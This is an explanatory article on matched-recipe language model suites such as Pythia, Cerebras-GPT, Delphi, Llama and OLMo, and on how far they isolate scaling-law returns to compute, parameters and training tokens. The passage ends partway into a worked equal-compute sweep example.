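# Matched-recipe model suites as evidence on returns to scale

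## What is a matched-recipe suite, and what are returns to scale?

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers have improved these models largely by giving them more adjustable numbers, more text to learn from, and more computation for training. A matched-recipe suite is a set of language models of several sizes that one team trains with the same procedure on the same dataset and releases so that others can compare them. Returns to scale are the gains from the extra size and computation, which researchers usually measure as a drop in the model's prediction error.

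Matched-recipe suites exist because comparing models from different makers is a poor way to measure returns to scale. Suppose one company's model is ten times the size of another's and answers more exam questions correctly. The gap may come from size, cleaner training text, a newer design or more patient tuning, and the two scores don't show how much each contributed. A larger model can even do worse. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared Gopher, a model with 280 billion adjustable numbers, with their own Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. Both took the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla read about four times as much text and did better across a large range of tests. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a benchmark of causal reasoning, reports that the link between accuracy and scale was clearer among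 models from one creator than across creators.

### Holding the recipe still

The recipe is everything that defines a training run apart from its scale. It covers the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network) and the rules that set the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each adjustment. A matched suite is a set of models trained with the same recipe at different scales.

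Pythia is the best-known designed experiment of this kind. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained eight model sizes on the same public text in the same order, and kept design choices uniform even where they expected this to hurt the small models. Some settings still vary with size, such as the learning rate, which is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. The definition of a recipe therefore fixes the rules for setting hyperparameters but lets their values vary. In Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the newer Delphi suite, a recipe turns a compute budget into a model configuration, the suite is the set of resulting models, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models predicts the larger ones.

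*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) gives the usual reason for choosing Pythia, the "clean isolation of scale effects". Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sought the same isolation for Chinese in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, which tests whether a word's improbability under a model predicts how long people look at it. Earlier work outside English had often relied on models with different architectures, training text and ways of dividing up words, so it could not isolate the effect of size. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained five models, the largest a hundred times the size of the smallest, on one Chinese corpus. The bigger models predicted reading times better for a detective novel and worse for news reports. Because all five models shared a corpus, differences in training data cannot explain that reversal.

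A released family is a set of models of several sizes that a company sells or publishes under one name. It is closer to a natural experiment, because the models also differ in other ways, which the company chose to suit its customers and budget. For example, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than is efficient for their size and then used the largest one to improve them. Both choices help the smaller models, so the performance gap between small and large is probably narrower than it would be if the models differed only in size.

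Studies that pool models from many developers are even further from an experiment. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 performance records to estimate the top range of benchmark scores at each level of training compute. These estimates are useful for judging what is attainable on a given budget. They don't measure the same thing as a suite, because the top range can move as recipes improve, even if the budget stays the same.

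### What goes into a training run

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. D is the number of tokens a model trains on, and N is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers mentioned above. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The three quantities are tied together by a rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Six operations per parameter per token gives

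C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The largest Pythia model has about 11.3 billion parameters, excluding the tables that convert between tokens and the network's internal numbers, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 2.0 × 10²² FLOP. For the Delphi model, with 6.70 billion parameters and 6.96 billion tokens, it gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while Marin reports 3 × 10²⁰. An estimate within ten per cent is good enough for comparisons that span factors of a thousand. The rule suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N must count only those in use.

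A frontier run is one of the largest training runs any developer has made at the time. Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) puts GPT-4's training run at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thousand times the largest Pythia run.

The compute lowers the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. The error on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.0 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 5%, as a geometric average, and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%.

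All of this describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. Post-training then tunes the model to follow instructions, match human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. A commercial model's test scores reflect both stages. Delphi and Pythia consist of pretrained models, so their differences and the returns to scale they measure reflect pretraining only.

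### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for loss as a function of N, D or C. Kaplan and colleagues used a plain power law, in which each multiplication of compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. They also noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, wrote that limit into the formula as a constant:

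L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. E is the loss floor, the fitted loss that no amount of scale removes. The difference, L − E, is the excess loss, which many papers, including *Effective Frontiers* (2026), call the reducible loss. A is the excess loss at one unit of compute, in whatever unit the researcher picks. The exponent α sets how fast the excess loss shrinks as compute grows.

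A floor above zero makes sense because text is not fully predictable. Even a perfect model could not be certain which word follows "she opened the". Henighan and colleagues therefore interpret E as an estimate of the data's randomness (its entropy). But E comes from a curve fit, and they said that even the largest language models of 2020 did not give them a meaningful estimate for natural language.

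The formula includes only C, but a developer can use the same C to train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) separates two questions, allocation (how to divide the compute) and return (how much the compute then improves the model). Hoffmann and colleagues studied allocation with equal-compute sweeps, which papers call "IsoFLOP" profiles. Each sweep is a set of runs that use the same compute but split it differently between parameters and tokens. They ran sweeps at nine compute levels. In each, loss fell and then rose again as the model grew. A run that uses the split with the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

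They also fitted a formula with both quantities in it. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the one above, it reads

L(N, D) = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

P/N^p is the penalty for a finite model and Q/D^q the penalty for finite training. With C fixed, D = C/(6N), so raising N shrinks the first penalty and enlarges the second. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets the slope of the loss with respect to N to zero and finds that the best N grows as C^(q/(p+q)). At that N, both penalties shrink as C^(−pq/(p+q)), so a compute-optimal series follows L(C) = E + A · C^(−α) with α = pq/(p+q). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the exponents fitted for Chinchilla as about 0.34 and 0.28, which makes α about 0.15.

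In a suite that holds D fixed, as Pythia does, loss levels off at E + Q/D^q, above the true floor E, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the Q/D^q term. With the constants from the same survey, that term is about 0.25 at 300 billion tokens, though the constants were fitted on different text from Pythia's. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that returns diminish when either N or D is fixed while the other grows. Interpreting a flattening curve from a suite therefore requires knowing how its designers varied N and D.

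### Smooth, diminishing and walled returns

The following example uses invented numbers, apart from the exponent of 0.15. Suppose a recipe has a loss floor of 2.0, and a run of 10²¹ FLOP reaches a loss of 3.0, so its excess loss is 1.0. The last column shows an imaginary recipe whose loss stops following the formula after 10²³ FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss by the formula | Excess loss | Gain from the last tenfold step | Loss with a wall after 10²³ |
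|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3.00 | 1.00 | – | 3.00 |
| 10²² | 2.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 2.71 |
| 10²³ | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 2.50 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.45 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.43 |

Returns are smooth when the runs lie on one unbroken curve. The second column is smooth throughout, so small runs are informative about large ones. Returns can be smooth whether they are large or small.

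Returns diminish when each further improvement takes more compute than the one before, and the formula always implies this. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, removing about 29% of it. Halving the excess takes 2^(1/0.15), about 100 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 100. The decline is steeper per operation. On average, each FLOP between 10²² and 10²³ reduces the excess loss by about a fourteenth as much as each FLOP between 10²¹ and 10²².

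Ord's essay argues that the scaling laws are impressively smooth and long-lasting, but that they describe poor scaling. GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. In the invented recipe, a 70-fold step would remove about 47% of the excess loss. Ord also calculates that halving the loss takes a million times the compute. That figure refers to the whole loss, whereas the factor of 100 above refers only to the excess. It comes from Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no floor and an exponent of 0.05. In the table, no amount of compute could halve the whole loss from 3.0, since the floor is 2.0. Exponents from formulas with and without a floor are therefore not comparable.

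A plain power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. Adding a floor bends the line, even when the excess loss above the floor follows a power law exactly. The essay takes the slight bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' curve to mean that scaling is worse than a power law. This is true of the total loss, but the bend is not evidence against the formula with a floor.

A shrinking gain in loss also does not show how much the gain is worth. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image-generation models to classify images. Classification kept improving with size, along its own power law, even where the generative loss had nearly reached its floor. Ord concedes that financial returns may also grow much faster than the technical measures.

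A recipe hits a wall when its loss curve flattens sooner than the formula predicts. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-line note on the writer Gwern's site, argues that this is what people mean by "diminishing returns" when they argue about scaling, since the known power laws always had diminishing returns. In the table, the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP should lower the loss by 0.15, but the recipe with a wall lowers it by only 0.05.

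To find a wall, researchers therefore compare a forecast with a held-out run, one that they left out of the fit. How large a miss counts as a wall depends on how precisely the smaller runs determine the floor. For example, a second curve for the invented recipe, with a floor of 2.1 and an exponent of 0.175, stays within 0.01 of the original between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, a difference that measurement noise could hide. At 10²⁵ FLOP it is about 0.03 higher. A held-out run 0.03 above the forecast would fit the second curve, and the sensible response would be to correct the floor. The walled recipe misses the forecast by 0.18 at the same compute, which is too much for either curve to fit.

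## Which suites exist, and what does each keep the same?

To tell a scaling wall from an ordinary forecast error, a researcher needs smaller runs that share a recipe with the held-out run. Several research teams have released suites for this comparison, and companies have released model families that resemble them. These suites and families differ in what they hold constant, and some hold less constant than their lists of model sizes suggest. They differ most in how the amount of training text changes with model size.

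### The same text for every size

Pythia has eight models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.0 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so every run took 143,000 steps, and the models all trained on the same text at any given step.

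Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies from different points in training. One dates from before training, ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest come every 1,000 steps. The team also released the tool that rebuilds each batch, so anyone can link a checkpoint to the text the model had read by then. They used this control over the training data to retrain parts of the suite with most pronouns switched to feminine ones for the last 7% or 21% of training, which lowered a measure of gender bias.

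Using the same batch size for every model could have hurt the small ones. The batch is four to eight times what was standard for models below a billion parameters, and the usual advice was that small models need small batches to train properly. The team found no such problem, and their small models scored about as well as other models of the same size.

The learning rate does vary, falling from 10 × 10⁻⁴ for the 70-million-parameter model to 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the next size up, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the two after that, and eventually 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the two largest. These settings largely follow GPT-3's.

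The shape of the network also varies, and less evenly. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The 410-million model has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, while the 1.0-billion model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The ratio of width to depth rises from 43 to 128 between these two models, then falls to 85 at the next size. Comparing the 410-million and 1.0-billion models therefore partly means comparing a deep, narrow network with a shallow, wide one.

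Because the training text is fixed, smaller models train on far more tokens per parameter, from about 4,300 at 70 million parameters to 25 at 12 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues' compute-optimal ratio is about 20, so only the largest Pythia models come near it. The exact figures depend on whether the parameter count includes the token-conversion tables. The smallest model has only 18.9 million parameters outside these tables, which puts its ratio nearer 16,000. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without the tables, which makes the largest model 600 times the size of the smallest, while the models' names imply about 170 times.

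A second copy of the suite was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That version has 207 billion tokens, so these models read it about one and a half times to reach 300 billion. The standard models did not finish one pass, because the full Pile has 334 billion tokens. The two copies therefore differ in whether the models reread data, as well as in whether the data contains near-duplicates. The team suggests comparing checkpoints from just before and just after the second pass begins, and found no evidence that the second pass hurt test scores.

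The Pythia models were less closely matched when EleutherAI, the research group behind them, first released them. The 160-million, 410-million and 1.4-billion models used batches of four million tokens, while the other sizes used two million. The learning rate also fell to a tenth of its starting value in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters but to zero in the two largest, according to EleutherAI's release notes. In April 2023 EleutherAI released retrained versions of every model, which removed both differences. Anyone using the original models still has to account for the labelling of checkpoints, because for the three sizes with larger batches, the checkpoint marked step 1,000 comes from the 500th step.

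One mismatch remained after the Pythia models were retrained. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, a third-party guide to the checkpoints, reports that the settings for the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models left out a value that controls the random numbers a network starts from. Those two models therefore started differently from the six smaller ones, so Pythia's models differ in more than size. The two affected models are also the ones that matter most for extrapolating to larger sizes.

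Pythia models can also differ by chance, since each is a single training run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses models from a later extension, PolyPythias, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. There are ten models of each size, trained with different random seeds (the number that fixes a run's random choices), so researchers can measure how much runs of the same size differ by chance. Nobody has done the same for the larger Pythia models, which would cost far more to retrain.

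Meta's *OPT* (2022) has a similar intended design and includes much larger models, with nine sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues matched Pythia's token count to OPT's. But some OPT models have as few as two checkpoints, compared with 154 for each Pythia model. Meta's staff also lowered the learning rate by hand when the loss became unstable during the largest run, so the 175-billion-parameter model did not follow a preset schedule.

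*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) also gives every model the same amount of text, but it varies the network's shape. The suite has 22 models in five size groups, from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. Groups at the small end have up to five shapes, while those at the large end have three (standard, wide and deep). Depth ranges from 3 to 80 layers across the suite. Each model was trained on 350 billion tokens of Dolma 1.7, a public corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, in batches of about four million tokens.

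The learning rate in Gemstones stays constant after a short warm-up. Most recipes lower it towards the end of training, which improves the final model, but a checkpoint from halfway through such a run has not had this cooldown, so it is a poor stand-in for a finished run on half the text. A constant rate keeps every checkpoint in the same state, so McLeish and colleagues could use all of them to fit scaling laws. They saved one every two billion tokens, more than 4,000 in total.

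They then varied the recipe. For each model, they took checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens and trained them a little longer while lowering the learning rate to zero. They also trained every model for 100 billion tokens at half the original learning rate. These extra runs make it possible to check whether the fitted scaling law changes with the recipe, which Pythia doesn't allow. The researchers also replaced the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D with a more detailed count of training compute, because the rule misjudges very wide and very narrow networks.

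### Text in proportion to size

Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, trained seven models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters on the Pile, keeping the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant at about 20 (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023, *Cerebras-GPT*). The smallest model was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens and the largest on 257 billion. Batch size and learning rate differ between models.

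The largest Cerebras-GPT and Pythia runs used about the same compute, 2 × 10²² FLOP, but the smallest Cerebras-GPT run used much less than the smallest Pythia run. Cerebras-GPT increases training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the size and spans a factor of about 14,000 across the seven models, compared with about 600 for Pythia. In the formula with separate penalties for N and D, both penalties shrink as the Cerebras-GPT models grow, whereas only the N penalty shrinks in Pythia. A flattening of the Cerebras-GPT curve therefore can't come from a fixed supply of text.

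Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were both trained on the Pile, which McLeish and colleagues note has since been taken down because of copyright. Without a public source for that text, nobody can easily extend either suite to larger models using the same data.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the ratio fixed, at 100 tokens per parameter. It tests whether small experiments can be used to pick the best training text for a large model. The suite has 1,050 models, with 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 corpora with three random seeds. Each corpus therefore provides its own small matched suite. The ratio is five times the compute-optimal one because developers often train small models for longer than is efficient, to get a better model that still takes little compute to run.

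DataDecide uses a program called the OLMo model ladder to set the batch size and learning rate from the model's size, following rules from earlier research. OLMo's developers chose the network shapes by hand. The DataDecide team calls each corpus a "data recipe", though only the text differs between them. All three runs at 1 billion parameters finished, but for smaller models the second and third runs stopped after 25% of the target compute. The full repeats are useful because, at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached two percentage points of accuracy for some corpora on most tasks.

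### Many splits at each compute budget

Equal-compute sweeps cover more combinations of N and D than suites with fixed text or a fixed ratio, which each follow a single path through them. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models in equal-compute sweeps, 85 on each of three datasets. One dataset contains only permissively licensed text, one is filtered web text, and one mixes web text with machine-written rephrasings of it. Each dataset has around a dozen models at each of seven compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

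Held and colleagues lacked the resources to tune every model's hyperparameters separately, so they started from one tuned configuration and wrote rules that set the hyperparameters from network width and compute budget. They used the same rules for all three datasets, which let them ask whether a trend found on one kind of text also appears on another. They were interested in uneven gains, for example in whether performance on humanities questions catches up with performance on science as compute rises.

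Delphi extends this approach to larger runs. It comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in public. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 88 runs in the suite. Of these, 81 belong to sweeps between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Marin held out the other seven. Three held-out runs use 10²¹ FLOP and three use 10²², with a different seed each time, and one uses 10²³. The model at 10²² FLOP has 9.7 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens, according to *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, an online demo. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, according to Marin's description. Marin registered a forecast of the largest run's loss in advance.

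One model in Marin's Delphi suite, trained with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. At Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens. Marin tried several such splits of compute between parameters and tokens, so it did not have to take the ratio from another team's recipe.

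The usual way to estimate the optimum from a sweep is to fit a parabola to the losses and find its minimum. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* notes that this requires at least three fitted parameters for each compute budget, plus two for the final power law. The method is simple, but it assumes the loss is symmetric around the optimum, which may not be true.

Pythia used one batch size throughout, while Delphi's rules change it from run to run. The 7-billion-token run at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP used batches of 32 sequences, and the largest run used batches of 2,048 (both calculated from token and step counts). Delphi also lowers the learning rate for runs that train on more text, multiplying it by (2.5 billion/D)^0.3, where D is the number of training tokens. This factor is 0.74 for the 7-billion-token run and 0.19 for the largest. Further rules adjust the learning rate for the network's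 size. Marin's optimiser, AdamH, keeps the overall magnitude of each weight matrix at its starting value, so it does not need weight decay, a hyperparameter that other recipes have to set.

The shape of the network varies less across model sizes than in Pythia. Width divided by depth is 101 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 105 for the 25-billion-parameter one. All runs use the same mixture of English-heavy web text, computer code and mathematical writing, and Marin publishes the code to rebuild it. The largest model was trained only once, so the effect of chance on its loss is unknown.

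Companies run their own sweeps before large training runs, and sometimes publish the results without the models. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) uses data on 133 runs from the sweep for Llama 3, at ten compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. The losses come from a public collection of values read off published charts. Outsiders can refit a scaling law to these numbers, but they can't test the models on new questions or check how closely the recipes matched.

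### Llama

The first Llama family comes closer to a matched suite than most commercial releases. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters with the same architecture, data mixture and batch size. The two smaller models were trained on 1.0 trillion tokens at a learning rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion at half that rate. Comparing a model from the smaller pair with one from the larger pair therefore changes size, amount of text and learning rate together.

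According to *Llama 2* (2023), all four sizes trained on 2.0 trillion tokens, but their architectures differ. Only the 34-billion and 70-billion-parameter models use grouped-query attention, in which parts of the network share their stored record of earlier tokens to save memory when the model is in use. The 7-billion and 13-billion models again trained with twice the learning rate of the larger two. Meta did not release the 34-billion model with the others, which left a gap between 13 and 70 billion parameters in the released suite.

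The differences between model sizes grew with Llama 3. The 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models were each trained on around 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 per parameter for the smallest and 39 for the largest. The first two, released in April 2024, were not trained on the same data. Meta's documentation at release listed the end date of the training text as March 2023 for the 8-billion model and December 2023 for the 70-billion one.

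*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports an experiment in which the developers ended training with a short period on high-quality mathematics and code. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school maths problems by 24%, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely gained. Even a training stage applied equally to both models can therefore narrow the gap between them.

Meta then made the 1-billion and 3-billion models of Llama 3.2 by cutting down the 8-billion model. It trained them to predict text and also to imitate the predictions of the 8-billion and 70-billion models, a method called distillation. The small models' losses therefore partly reflect the compute used to train the larger models, which the 6 × N × D rule leaves out. Including them in a chart of loss against compute would make the small models look too good for their compute and the returns to scale look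 too small.

### OLMo and Qwen

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is easier to check because the institute releases the training text and code as well as the models. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2.0 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 2.5 trillion, both from the Dolma corpus. The family has only two sizes, and they differ in training tokens and learning rate as well as parameters.

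OLMo 2 covers a wider range, with 7-billion, 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained on roughly 4, 5 and 6 trillion tokens. Of the three, only the 32-billion model uses grouped-query attention. Training for all of them ended with a stage on a richer mixture that included synthetic maths problems, so test scores reflect that stage as well as the long training on ordinary text before it. In OLMo 3, the smaller model was trained on more tokens, about 5.9 trillion for the 7-billion model and 5.5 trillion for the 32-billion one.

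Models from different generations are less closely matched. Between OLMo 1 and OLMo 2, the institute changed the data and rearranged the layers that keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range. The two 7-billion-parameter models therefore differ mainly in recipe and amount of text, so comparing them is useful for measuring progress in recipes but not returns to size.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists six dense models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens. On those figures, the smallest was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on over 1,100, both far above the compute-optimal ratio. Alibaba released pretrained versions only up to 14 billion parameters, so the 32-billion model is available only after post-training. Post-training also differs across sizes, since the *Qwen3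 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. An outsider who wants to study pretraining alone therefore has five sizes, and has to rely on Alibaba's claim that they were trained on the same data.

Families also tend to have few sizes, which would limit their value as evidence even if their recipes matched perfectly. The scaling law with a floor has three constants, so it can usually fit three models exactly, and testing it takes at least a fourth. Llama 3 has three sizes at its main release and OLMo 3 has two. Llama 1 has four, but the text and the learning rate change between the second and third sizes.

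### How a matched run comes apart

Some departures from the recipe are business decisions, and others happen because a large run goes wrong. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model, a separate project from Delphi, describes the second kind in unusual detail. Marin planned to scale up the recipe of an 8-billion-parameter model, keeping the same pretraining mixture and essentially the same optimiser and schedule but rescaling the learning rate. It took the network's dimensions from OLMo 2 32B.

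The loss spiked more often than it had at 8 billion parameters. After about 56,000 steps, Marin lowered the limit on the size of the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network, from 1.0 to 0.2. At about 72,000 steps it added a filter for unusually large updates. Neither change stopped the spikes, and by step 80,000 the run was at risk of failing. Neither restarting with a rebuilt optimiser state nor switching to a different optimiser fixed the problem.

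At step 80,000, Marin then moved the weights into a version of the network with QK-Norm, which rescales the query and key vectors in the attention layers, and continued training. The loss jumped but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. The batch size had changed twice earlier in the run because the number of available chips changed.

The final stage needed two attempts. Marin mixed in higher-quality text for the last 32,000 steps, as it had for the smaller model, and then found questions from the maths benchmark GSM8K in the training data. The shuffling method was also producing correlated batches. Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the stage with a better shuffle and different maths and code text. The first attempt scored 29% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and the second scored 43%. Compute doesn't explain the difference, because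 both attempts had the same size, architecture and number of tokens. If one attempt were compared with a smaller model that had a different final stage, a 14-point difference could easily be mistaken for a return to scale.

### The designs side by side

The table estimates the largest run's compute as C ≈ 6 × N × D, except for Delphi and the 2025 sweeps by Held and colleagues, where it gives the stated budgets. For Pythia, N excludes the conversion tables. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen3, the figures cover only pretraining.

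| Suite or family | Sizes (parameters) | Tokens per model | Held constant | What varies | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70M to 12B | 300B | Text, order, batch size | Learning rate, shape, starting values at the top two sizes | 2.0 × 10²² |
| OPT | 9, from 125M to 175B | About 300B | Token count | Learning rate, changed by hand in the largest run | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gemstones | 22 models, 50M to 2B | 350B | Corpus, batch size, token count | Shape (on purpose), learning rate | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
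| Cerebras-GPT | 7, from 111M to 13B | 2B to 257B | Corpus, 20 tokens per parameter | Batch size, learning rate | 2.0 × 10²² |
| DataDecide | 14, from 4M to 1B | Up to 100B | 100 tokens per parameter, rules for settings | Corpus (25), seed | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Held and colleagues (2025) | 85 models on each of 3 datasets | Set by the budget | Architecture, rules for settings | Split of compute, corpus (3) | 10²⁰ |
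| Delphi | 88 runs, largest 25B | Up to 628B | Data mixture, architecture, rules for settings | Split of compute, batch size, learning rate | 10²³ |
| Llama 1 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 1.0T or 1.4T | Architecture, data mixture, batch size | Token count, learning rate | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | 2.0T | Token count | Attention design, learning rate | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | About 15T | Approximate token count | End date of the text (first release), post-training with the largest model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
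| OLMo 1 | 1B, 7B | 2.0T, 2.5T | Corpus | Token count, learning rate | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | About 4T, 5T, 6T | Two-stage training | Token count, attention design | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T, 5.5T | Source of the text | Token count | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3 (dense) | 6, from 0.6B to 32B | 36T, reportedly | Token count, reportedly | Post-training of small models on larger ones' outputs | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |

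## How does loss change as models in a suite grow?

In the suites whose losses researchers have fitted, loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, and each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller drop than the one before. Researchers agree fairly well on how fast loss falls within the range they measured, but disagree on where it would stop, because they estimate the floor by fitting a curve to runs whose losses are well above it. The curve also depends on whether the training text grows with the model, so Pythia and Delphi measure different things.

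### The early fits

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted three power laws with no floor on the loss. Loss fell with the number of parameters N as N^(−0.076) when text was plentiful, and with the number of training tokens D as D^(−0.095) when the model was large enough. It fell with compute C as C^(−0.050) when compute was the only limit and the developer divided it well between model size and training tokens. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. The compute law held across eight powers of ten, with no sign of deviation at the upper end.

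The C in that law is an estimate of the least compute needed to reach a given loss, assuming very small batches, not the compute the runs used. The team fitted loss as a function of model size and number of training steps, then calculated which combination would reach each loss with the least compute. They concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with the number of tokens growing only as C^0.27.

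Hoffmann and colleagues came to a different conclusion in 2022, largely because the teams used slightly different recipes and counted parameters differently. They trained over 400 models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that parameters and tokens should grow together. Their fitted loss curve has a floor of 1.69 and a compute exponent of about 0.15.

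In 2023, Dey and colleagues fitted a curve to the seven Cerebras-GPT models, which span about four powers of ten in compute:

L(C) = 0.51 + (C / 5.98 × 10²²)^(−0.074)

The three fits look very different. To show how much they differ in practice, the last column of the table lists the drop in total loss under each fit for the same tenfold step. That step is within or close to the range of all three sets of runs.

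| Fit | Model sizes (parameters) | Loss floor | Compute exponent | Drop in loss from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 768 to 1.5B | None | 0.050 | 11% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 44M to 16B | 1.69 | 0.15 | 10% |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111M to 13B | 0.51 | 0.074 | 12% |

The exponents differ by a factor of three, but the drops are nearly the same. An exponent describes only how fast the loss above the fit's floor shrinks. When the floor is high, little of the loss is above it, and that part has to shrink quickly to match the measured drop. A fit with no floor can match the same drop with a small exponent because all of the loss is included.

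The floors also come from different text, split into tokens in different ways, so part of the gap between 0.51 and 1.69 has nothing to do with scaling. Even with a single dataset, the fitted floor depends on how parameters are counted, and some teams count the tables that convert tokens into numbers while others leave them out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* reports refits of Hoffmann and colleagues' data that imitate this difference by adding a constant to every model's parameter count. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted floor rose from 1.57 to 1.90 and the exponent for parameters rose from 0.20 to 0.48.

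Those shifts are large for the smallest model, which has only 42 million parameters. The researchers also tried three realistic ways of counting parameters, which differ by up to 15%, and none changed the fit much. Still, the estimated loss floors range from 1.57 to 1.90, which is wide compared with the loss left to remove. By Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, a compute-optimal run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have a loss about 0.16 above the floor, half the width of that range.

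### From an equal-compute sweep to a curve

To measure the return to compute, a researcher needs the best loss available at each budget. An equal-compute sweep finds it by trial. An artificial example from Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, shows how. They assume that loss follows this formula exactly:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 400/N^0.31 + 400/D^0.31

Suppose a researcher has a training budget of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the number of parameters times the number of training tokens must be about 10²⁰. The researcher trains several models with different splits between parameters and tokens and records their losses.

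| Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 100B | 2.49 |
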